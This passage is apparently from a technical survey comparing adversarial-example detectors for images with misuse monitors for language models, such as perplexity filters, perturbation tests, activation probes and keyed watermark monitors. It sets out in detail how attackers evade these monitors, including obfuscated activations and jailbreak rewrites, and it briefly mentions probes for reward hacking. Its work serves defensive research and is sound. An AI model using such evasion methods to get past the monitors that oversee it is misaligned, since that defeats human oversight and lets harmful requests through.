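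The log-odds test passed the check, even though informed attackers had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. It probably passed because Roth and colleagues had tried an informed attack of their own, which lowered their claim, but only to a believable level. Their results against fixed attacks alone would have implied a robust accuracy above 79%, unless the network also misclassified about a fifth of natural images. Passing the check shows only that a claim implies no more robustness than existing classifiers achieve, so it is little reason to trust a detector.

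Classifiers have improved since 2022. Bunzel gives an accuracy of 75.28% for a budget of 8/255, which is close to what Tramèr's comparison classifier reached at half that budget. Such figures depend partly on the attack. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the technique used in the top-ranked classifier, reports 78.21% for that type of network against a single, simpler attack.

At least two of the failed claims would still fail today. They implied that classifiers exist with robust accuracies of 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. A larger budget never makes an attack harder, so a classifier that scores at most 75.28% at 8/255 can't reach either figure. The 30% in the table is harder to update, because RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at a total distance of 0.5, not 1.45.

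### Certified detectors and classifiers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof, for each image it covers, that no change within the budget can cause an undetected error, so a better attack can't lower its reported robust accuracy. Tramèr compared Zhang and colleagues' certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with Sheikholeslami and colleagues' certified detector from 2021.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
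|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

In both cases, the option to reject images let the detector cover changes about twice as large at nearly the same accuracy. Detection is easier than correct classification to that extent, and the detector in the table is fast enough to use.

The theorem doesn't guarantee such a close match. A certificate often fails to cover images on which the defence is robust, and a slow program that checked every possible change could certify more of them. Two comparisons are also too few to establish a general rule. But they come from separate teams that used different methods, and they are the only figures here that a stronger attack can't lower.

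### What extra computing time could change

The search in the construction is impractical because a neural network accepts and rejects images in a complicated pattern. Gradient descent might miss a nearby accepted image, but the proof requires a search that never fails. Even an excellent detector may therefore not yield a usable classifier.

The plausibility check also assumes that a slow classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. With adversarial training, a network can learn to resist attacks on all of its CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new ones. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector and uses its extra computing time only when classifying an input. Tramèr presents this as evidence rather than proof, and acknowledges that nobody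 knows whether unlimited computing time at that stage would help.

Later theoretical work suggests that extra computing time can sometimes help a defence. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that a defence that does extra computation after it receives an input can be strictly stronger than any defence that fixes its model in advance. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and the result concerns generative tasks, in which many outputs can be correct. The result therefore weakens the general argument that computing time doesn't help, but it doesn't show that any of the 12 image detectors were as good as their results implied.

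Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found that detecting an attack and answering correctly despite it are equivalent problems for classification, though in a different mathematical setting from Tramèr's. They are not equivalent for generative tasks. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there is a generative task in which a defender can answer correctly despite attacks but can't detect them, so detection can be harder.

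### Why the theorem doesn't extend to harmful text

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and also describes the attacker's limits. Even some attacks on images don't meet this requirement. For example, an attacker may cover part of a picture with a conspicuous patch, which researchers usually measure by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. This measure breaks the triangle inequality because two small patches in opposite corners can't count as one small patch.

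A person who wants harmful help from a language model can reword the whole request. Distance between texts can be measured, for example by counting the letter changes needed to turn one into the other, but the person doesn't have to stay close to any particular text. The defender also has no original harmless input whose correct label could be recovered. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how well a monitor can detect harmful requests, and the plausibility check can't be applied to a probe's reported detection rate.

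### Prompt filters with less computing power than the model

A different kind of proof does apply to text, because it limits the filter's computing power instead of the distance between inputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that read a prompt and decide whether to pass it to a language model. They proved that some models have harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds that this holds for any definition of harm.

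The result has four main assumptions:

- **The filter is much faster than the model.** If the model can spend about t steps on each token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly t^c steps, for some fixed c between 0 and 1. If c were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have about a million. A filter with half the model's computing power would not be covered.
- **The filter works from outside.** Its developers can try prompts on the model while they train the filter, but the filter doesn't have the model's weights when it is in use.
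- **Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.** Otherwise, it could simply reject everything or keep a short list of permitted prompts.
- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** These are problems that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set number of steps, one after another, however many processors they have.

The best-known time-lock puzzle is to find the result of squaring a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. If n = 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, and that exponent can be replaced by 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which gives 2⁴ = 16.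 When the primes are hundreds of digits long and t is very large, cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has no comparable shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that any model in use is like this. Ball and colleagues designed the model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works for every model, whatever its internals. That is a fair objection to a universal filter, but it gives little indication of how well a filter would protect a particular commercial model.

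Ball and colleagues also go further than their theorem when they conclude that filtering takes computing resources comparable to the model's own. The theorem leaves open how well a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power could do. They also prove that a filter that reads the model's answers can fail even with more computing power than the model, but this stronger result applies only if judging the harm takes more computation than the filter has. They note that if harm is easy to recognise in an answer, a filter for it is easy to build.

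The theorem doesn't cover monitors that read the model's internals. A perplexity filter that runs a small, separate language model fits its assumptions, but an activation probe doesn't, because the large model's computing power produces the activations that the probe reads. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's architecture and weights, but they don't prove that such access is enough. The benefit may also depend on where the probe is attached, since a probe that reads only early activations, before the model has done most of its computation on a prompt, may have little more useful information than a fast outside filter.

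## Do monitors of language models fail in the same way?

Monitors of language models share the main weakness of image detectors. Researchers with full access to a model and its monitor have found inputs that get harmful answers and still score as harmless. Defenders are better off than they were with images in two ways. People who attack a commercial model rarely have its weights, and they need a useful answer rather than just a wrong label. But a prompt doesn't have to stay close to any original, so attackers have far more inputs to choose from.

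### Perplexity filters

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that a computer search could find strings of tokens that made language models comply with harmful requests. The strings usually looked like gibberish, so several teams tried to detect them by measuring how improbable the text was. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i )

where p_i is the probability that a language model gives token i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the four tokens of a short request have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25. The perplexity is about 4.5. If four more tokens follow, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole text rises to about 211. A filter with a threshold of 100 would accept the first text and flag the second.

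Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2, a small and by then old language model. The optimised strings had extremely high perplexity, but so did some harmless prompts, and a simple threshold produced too many false alarms. They reduced the false alarms by training a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) also tried an informed attack in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. With the search methods of the time, it was difficult to keep perplexity low while also making the model comply. As with the image detectors, a better search might have succeeded, and later attacks written in fluent language did get past perplexity filters.

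Perplexity measures how surprising the wording is, which has little to do with what the text asks for. A perplexity filter can block gibberish, and so force attackers to write fluently, but a harmful request in plain English has low perplexity and will pass.

### Perturbing the prompt

Two other early defences adapted the idea behind noise-response detectors. They altered the prompt slightly and checked whether the model's willingness to answer changed.

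Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed SmoothLLM, which works in three steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a random few per cent of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and check whether each answer complies or refuses.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers from the winning side.

Changing a small share of the characters in the optimised strings usually stopped them from working. If an attack still works on 20% of altered copies, the chance that the model complies with more than half of ten copies is about 0.6%, so a majority vote would almost always block it. If the attack works on 90% of altered copies, that chance is 99.8%, and the vote offers almost no protection. The vote also multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of copies.

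*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) measures the change more finely. It defines a prompt's refusal loss as 1 minus the share of sampled answers that refuse, so a prompt refused in 2 of 10 samples has a loss of 0.8. The detector first flags any prompt that the model refuses more than half the time. For the rest, it adds small random shifts to the numbers that represent the tokens and estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes. If the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after a tiny shift, the slope is steep and the detector flags the prompt. The model answers an ordinary question with or without the shift, so the slope is close to zero.

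Hu and colleagues found steeper slopes around attacks than around harmless prompts. As with the log-odds test for images, this pattern may have held only for the attacks that existed at the time. Neither defence has a signal to detect if an attack survives small changes, and a request in ordinary words usually keeps its meaning when a few letters are wrong.

### How activation probes work

Perplexity filters and perturbation tests respond to side effects of particular attacks. An activation probe looks for the harmful content itself, as the model represents it. For the token at position t, a linear probe computes

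p_t = σ(w · h_t + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h_t is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned offset. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and an offset of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the probe's score is 0.73.

The activations can come from one layer or many. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through. Using every layer still takes little computation. They estimate that an all-layer probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

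A prompt has many tokens, so the designer must also decide how to combine their scores. Let z_t be the score of token t before σ converts it to a probability, and suppose the monitor flags anything above 0. A harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each with z = 4, and every other token has z = −2. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is 1, so the monitor flags the prompt. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −1.99, so the monitor misses the request.

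Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this, because the maximum is 4 in both prompts. But then a single harmless token that scores high by chance can trigger a false alarm, and this becomes more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and the scores are independent, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000.

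A compromise is to average over a short window, slide the window along the text and take the highest average. One stray token at 4 among nine at −2 gives an average of −1.4, which passes, while ten harmful tokens in a row give 4. Another approach lets the probe learn which tokens deserve attention. An attention probe computes

Σ a_t · v_t / Σ a_t

where v_t is a token's score and a_t is a positive weight, both computed from its activations. This is still an average over the whole prompt, so a long enough text can outweigh a short harmful passage. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

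### Training a probe to score every token

Training data usually carries one label for a whole conversation, but a monitor that can interrupt an answer needs a score at every token. If two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe toward 50% throughout the opening, because the same text appears once with each label.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e^(z_t), so training concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. If two tokens have z of −3 and 2, the first gets 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can then score the opening of a conversation as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later turns harmful. In a harmless conversation, the same rule heavily penalises any token with a high score. They also average scores over 16 tokens during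 training, and both changes reduced the share of successful attacks.

Alfano and colleagues had a language model split each recorded session into separate requests, actions and explanations, and label each one by answering a fixed set of policy questions. Probes trained on these labels were better at locating the harmful part of a session than probes trained on one label per session, but worse at deciding whether the session contained any harm.

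### Unusual activations and harmful ones

A detector of unusual activations learns only what harmless activations look like. A common version records their average μ and their covariance matrix S, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. It then scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance,

√[ (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

which measures the distance from the average in units of normal variation.

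Suppose a model has two activations that vary independently around 0 on harmless prompts, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. Harmful requests raise the first activation, so a probe trained to detect them uses only that one. An input with activations of (2.5, 0) gets a high probe score but is only 2.5 standard deviations from the harmless mean, a distance that harmless prompts sometimes reach. An input with activations of (0, 1) gets a probe score of 0 but is 10 standard deviations from the mean.

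The probe can therefore detect harm in a request whose activations are otherwise ordinary, but changes in directions it doesn't use don't affect its score. The distance measures changes in every direction, but it also flags harmless but rare prompts, such as questions in a language missing from the sample.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues that any defence which compares activations at one layer with a harmless reference can't stop an attack whose activations fall inside that reference. Mitra noted in November 2026 that, because of errors in the evaluation code, the experiments no longer support the reported results. The argument doesn't depend on those experiments and is close to true by definition, but it leaves open whether an input can have such activations and still make the model do something harmful.

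### What developers run

The probes that the large developers describe differ mainly in how they combine tokens. Alfano and colleagues compare them as follows:

| Developer | Computation on each token | Combining tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | One turn |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Highest attention-weighted window | Whole conversation |
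| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention that favours recent tokens | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent network, which updates a running memory | One passage |

Anthropic tested its two-stage system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording which exchanges it would have refused. The linear probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. For the exchanges sent on, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's public summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, puts the extra computation at about 1%.

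Some newer probes look for misconduct by the model instead of by the user. OpenAI's internal monitoring uses probes and a model-based reviewer, followed by an investigative agent and automated investigations, and people respond to the findings. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

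Developers also use a model's own judgement to monitor its conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude write a short safety assessment after each of its answers. Like a probe, this method reuses computation from the conversation, but it produces text and improves as the model does. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic has used the method alongside its other classifiers since June 2026.

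### From short prompts to long ones

Probes can fail badly even when nobody is trying to evade them. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on only short prompts and short conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and set the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts containing whole code repositories. The harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares some of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

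| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Red-team rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
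| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The two probes that averaged over the whole prompt missed nearly all the long attacks. The linear probe that used the highest moving average caught them, but it flagged one in seven harmless long prompts and three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It therefore missed few rewritten attacks partly because it flagged so much. The attention probe with short windows avoided both problems.

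Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best design performed about as well as the windowed probe, and both relied on high-scoring tokens instead of an overall average.

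Combining a probe with a language model also helped. The combined system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer errors than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error are wide. The error measure also counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a different weighting might favour another system.

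*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) shows the same sensitivity to unfamiliar data. To detect attacks spread over several turns, Kulkarni tracked how far a model's activations moved during a conversation. The detector caught 93.8% of attacks in artificial conversations, but only 47% to 71% in a collection of real ones, even when its training data included examples from that collection.

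### Probes under attack

Bailey and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2026) that optimised inputs could cut the true positive rate of some harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%. Detectors of unusual activations were also vulnerable. Some probe designs were harder to evade than others, and evading the monitors made the model worse at writing database queries, a complex task. They concluded that better designs can reduce the vulnerability but not remove it.

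*Activation Monitoring* (2024), an earlier paper, is more favorable to probes, reporting that they were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and more robust to attack, whatever level of access the attacker had. The two results are compatible, because a probe can resist attacks better than a text classifier and still fail against a strong enough attack. The comparison also depends on the classifier. The windowed probe missed about twice as many of the rewritten attacks in the table as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is much more capable than the small safety classifiers common in 2024.

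In the attacks called "adaptive red teaming", another Gemini model rewrote each request once, without feedback from the monitors, so the results are also weaker evidence about informed attackers than the name suggests. The probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, and its miss rate on the rewritten ones was almost five times as high. An attacker who could learn from the probe's decisions might do better still. However, some of the increase may come from requests that became less clearly harmful when rewritten, although Kramár and colleagues checked that the model's answers to them were still harmful.

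Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during attacks on other defences, in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly the same as for the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two text classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. *Activation Monitoring* also found no correlation between the errors of probes and those of text classifiers. These results are a practical reason to use both, although errors that are independent on recorded attacks may become correlated when someone attacks both monitors at once.

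In tests of Anthropic's combined system, people attacked the actual defence and could adjust to its refusals. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Tests of the previous generation, which had no probe, found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four such vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be roughly one in nine if attempts are independent.

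The testing programme can also miss attacks that more skilled people would find. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate version, which used two text classifiers and no probe. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Alfano and colleagues found that probes had a larger advantage in long sessions with AI agents. At the looser of their two settings, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model, caught 72.7%. But the probe had been trained specifically for this task, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models detected more attacks than the probe when all were held to a low rate of false alarms.

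### Which differences help the defender

**Text is discrete.** An attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient in small steps, but can only replace a token with another token, and the gradient may point toward a combination of numbers that matches no token. There are also too many possibilities to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens. This helps the defender and probably explains much of the difficulty Jain and colleagues had in evading perplexity filters. But it only makes solutions harder to find, as hidden gradients did with images. Better search methods can reduce the advantage, and an attacker who writes the text by hand or with a language model doesn't need gradients.

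**Text has no natural perturbation budget.** An altered photograph has to look like the original, but a person who wants harmful help can reword the whole request. Some defenses protected image classifiers only against small changes, and detectors that relied on small changes being fragile have no counterpart when changes can be large. An attacker can also vary the length of a prompt from a hundred tokens to a million, while an image classifier usually takes inputs of one fixed size. The results on long prompts show how much length can affect a probe.

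**The attacker needs a useful result.** An attack on an image classifier needs to cause only one wrong label, but an attacker who wants a language model's help with a harmful task may need the model to get many steps right. This requirement partly makes up for the lack of a fixed limit on how much the input can change. A probe reads the same activations the model uses to produce its answer, so an input that hides harmful content from the probe may also make that content harder for the model to use.

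Cunningham and colleagues measured a similar drop in performance with two attacks on Anthropic's earlier text classifiers. They applied the attacks to harmless four-choice science questions, where guessing would get 25% right. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

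The model's loss of ability helps defenders most when the harmful task is difficult. A weakened model may be good enough for someone who wants a simple fact or a short piece of code. The loss also varies from attack to attack, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. But the attacker still needs a useful answer, so a monitor that misses the request can still flag the answer. Alfano and colleagues' probe scores both, though it detects harmful requests more reliably than harmful assistance.

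**Attackers usually lack the weights.** Bailey and colleagues assumed access to the model's internals, but customers of a commercial model can't compute the probe's gradient and may not learn whether a refusal came from the monitor or the model. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026), which proposes a monitor with a secret key, separates attackers who know only how a monitor works from those who can also submit inputs and see its decisions. Both kinds of attacker are weaker than those in most image experiments, so the immediate risk to a commercial service may be lower than successful attacks with full access suggest.

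This advantage disappears for models whose weights anyone can download, since the user can run the model without the monitor. For commercial models, the advantage is real but limited. The people who tested Anthropic's systems did not have the models' weights, and neither did whoever wrote the published jailbreaks that at least sometimes got past each monitor Kramár and colleagues tested. Kramár and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could bypass most existing safeguards for language models.

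**Harm is harder to define than alteration.** An image detector has to separate natural pictures from deliberately altered ones, and whoever altered a picture knows the correct label. A misuse monitor has to separate people breaking into a computer system from people testing its security, and both may send nearly the same request. Even experts may disagree about the label. As a result, the scores for harmless and harmful requests overlap before anyone tries to evade the monitor, and an attacker can imitate harmless users whose requests the monitor has to accept.

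## What makes such a monitor harder to evade?

To evade a monitor, an attacker must know how changes to the input affect its score and find an input that achieves their aim and still passes. Defenders can withhold that knowledge, reduce the number of such inputs, or add monitors that use other evidence. These defences mostly make evasion harder. Only certified image detectors have been proven to prevent it, and only for small changes to an image.

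### A direction chosen by a secret key

An ordinary activation probe looks for a direction in the activations that already separates harmful text from harmless text. Anyone with the same base model and similar data can train another probe and find nearly the same direction, so keeping the original probe secret gives little protection. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) choose a direction at random and train the model to use it:

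1. A secret key generates a random list of numbers, w, with one number for each activation in a chosen layer.
2. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations point along w when it gives a harmful answer and the opposite way when it gives a harmless one. A penalty for changing the probabilities of the next token keeps the model's behaviour close to the original.
3. While the model writes an answer, the monitor compares the activations h_t for each token with w:
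   c_t = (h_t · w) / (‖h_t‖ ‖w‖)
   This number, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. The monitor averages the similarities, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with similarities of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. With weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the score is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, while a plain average would be 0.17. Later tokens get more weight on the assumption that harmful answers become more explicit as they go on.

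An attacker can build a copy of this monitor but has to guess the key that sets its random direction. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 3,600 activations, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√3,600, or 0.017. An answer whose activations avoid the copy's direction may therefore still have activations that point along the real one.

Aremu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the method, has the base model and unlimited computing power, and can send the deployed model any number of prompts. The attacker does not have the key or the fine-tuned weights and never learns which answers the monitor flagged. The table shows the share of harmful answers that four monitors missed at a 1% false positive rate, using one type of automated attack on a 7-billion-parameter model.

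| Monitor | Reads | Attack designed without the monitor | Attack adapted to a copy of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed monitor | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The key reduces evasion, but by much less than the main claim of a drop from at least 79% to 37%. The keyed monitor missed 68% of fixed attacks, which ignore the monitor, and an informed attacker can always use one of those instead of adapting. If each monitor is judged by the kind of attack that evades it more often, the keyed monitor misses 68% of harmful answers and the others miss 88% to 93%. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of attack produced different sets of harmful answers.

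The clearest evidence that the key helps comes from a comparison with the ordinary probe, which Aremu and colleagues trained on the same data and layers. Building a copy raised evasion of the ordinary probe by 18 points but gave no advantage against the keyed monitor.

Attacks adapted to one key still evaded monitors with other keys 24% to 59% of the time. Aremu and colleagues think that some harmful answers produce a weak signal under any key. An attacker who obtained the real key could evade the monitor every time. The protection probably also depends on keeping the fine-tuned weights secret, because the direction is built into them. Fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at some tasks, reducing its score on a coding test from 82.3% to 80.1%.

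### Keeping a key secret or a design secret

According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a secret that a defence relies on should be easy to replace, and attackers should not be able to extract it by querying the system. A monitor's secret design is hard to replace. Everyone who has worked on the monitor knows the design, and if it leaks, the developer has to invent a new one.

A key is easier to replace. Fine-tuning the watermarked model took about four hours on one graphics processor, though a much larger model would need far more computing power. It is less clear whether attackers could extract the key, since Aremu and colleagues didn't test attackers who can see the monitor's decisions. A provider can hide those decisions if it only reviews flagged conversations later, but blocking flagged answers reveals many of them.

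Two 2018 papers proposed keyed detectors for images. *The Taboo Trap* checks a secretly chosen set of activations. A company could use different keys in its consumer and industrial products, so that attacks developed on one wouldn't work on the other. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* gives each class a secret code and flags an image if the network's output doesn't match any of them.

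But a key doesn't guarantee protection. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed attacks could bypass an earlier keyed defence for images, and proposes using several keys instead of one.

### The log-odds test when attackers can only query it

The log-odds test, which fails completely once attackers have full access, shows how much protection secrecy can restore. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested it against attackers who had training images but not the network's weights. The attackers submitted the images to the defended classifier, which returned either a class or a flag for each. They trained their own network on the returned classes, altered images to fool that network, and submitted the altered images to the defended classifier.

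The test helped on CIFAR-10. When attackers had all the training images, it reduced their best attack's success rate from 74.1% against an undefended classifier to 42.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the success rate fell only from 88.9% to 86.5%.

Even the CIFAR-10 result overstates the benefit, because this version of the test flagged many natural images. This reduced accuracy on them by 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST. Flagging images at random, with the same loss of accuracy, would have cut the attackers' success to about 57% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. The test did better than chance on CIFAR-10 but worse on Fashion-MNIST.

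Withholding the training data helped much more. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, attackers succeeded 21% of the time against the undefended classifier and 10% of the time against the defended one.

The attackers in this study didn't try to imitate natural logits. Mahmood and colleagues also left out attacks that search for a successful image by submitting many versions of it, because they expected the test's random noise to disrupt such searches. An attacker who tried either method might have done better.

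Keeping the monitor secret makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Some inputs would still pass the monitor, and an attacker may find one by using a good copy of it, making many attempts or learning its details from a leak.

### Training a detector against its attacker

Another approach is to change the detector so that fewer altered inputs can pass. In adversarial training, one optimiser looks for images that fool the classifier and the detector, while another adjusts the detector to catch them. The detector's weights φ are chosen to minimise

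average over images x of { max over δ of [ L_f(x + δ) + L_g(x + δ) ] }

where δ is the attacker's change, which has to stay within the perturbation budget. L_f is high when the classifier gets the altered image wrong, and L_g is high when the detector accepts it. The attacker controls δ and the defender controls φ.

This method could in principle prevent evasion, because if training could drive the worst case low enough for every image, no permitted change would meet both of the attacker's requirements. But nobody can compute the worst case exactly, so developers use a gradient search instead, and the detector learns only from the attacks that the search finds.

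Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, used this method to train a separate detection network that reads the whole image. For each batch of natural images, they attacked the classifier and the current detector together, using the search methods Bryniarski and colleagues developed to avoid wasting the budget. They then trained the detector on equal numbers of natural and altered images. They left the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy on natural images that passed the detector stayed the same.

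Before this training, the detectors caught nearly all fixed attacks. But at a budget of 16/255 and a 5% false positive rate, informed attacks got past them an average of 84% of the time on CIFAR-10, and 98% on house numbers and on 50 classes from ImageNet. After the training, informed attacks succeeded an average of 1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two datasets.

### Why this retraining seemed to work

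Hosseini and colleagues retrained their detector for 25 rounds and gained almost nothing against new attacks. Their detector received only 20 numbers derived from the logits. One likely reason retraining worked better for Lapid and colleagues is that their detectors received the whole image, so an attack can't evade them just by matching the classifier's usual statistics.

The perturbation budget may also matter. It was 16/255, twice as large as in the earlier experiment. A larger budget should help an ideal attacker, but a search that uses most of it also leaves larger traces for a detector to learn.

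Earlier detectors depended heavily on the size of the changes an attack made. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes one that was trained on ready-made attacks of a single strength and then missed weaker ones. Training it on one type of attack also did not prepare it for another type that changed only a few pixels. The detectors from 2024 had a similar but milder weakness. Attacks limited to smaller changes succeeded against them up to 17% of the time.

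That result also casts doubt on the near-perfect figures at 16/255. A larger budget never makes an attack harder, so the search at 16/255 must have missed attacks, possibly because of hidden gradients.

Other details suggest a weak search. Each step could move a pixel by 0.03, almost half the budget, which makes it easy to jump over a small region of successful images. One detector stopped 63% of informed attacks on CIFAR-10 before it was trained against them, although most similar detectors stopped less than 5%. Lapid and colleagues found that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps against the trained detectors. They interpret this as resistance, but hidden gradients would produce the same pattern.

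The results are surprisingly good by Tramèr's plausibility check as well. One CIFAR-10 detector missed no attacks at 16/255 and had a 5% false positive rate, and the classifier used with it got 6.6% of natural images wrong. If those rates held against every attack, robust accuracy with detection would be at least 88%. That would imply a slow classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the best classifier on the public ranking.

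We have better evidence about the earlier defence that uses a separate detector for each class, from *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019). It remained partly effective when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it.

Adversarial training makes image detectors harder to evade and may prevent some attacks within the attack budget. It requires a lot of computation because every training step includes a full attack. Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes to keep the computation manageable. The method is harder to apply to text because developers can't list the permitted changes to a request.

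### Signals that an attack needs

If hiding a monitor's signal always made the attack fail, no input could both evade the monitor and succeed, however well the attacker searched. Researchers have found signals that partly work this way, but haven't shown that they can reliably design one.

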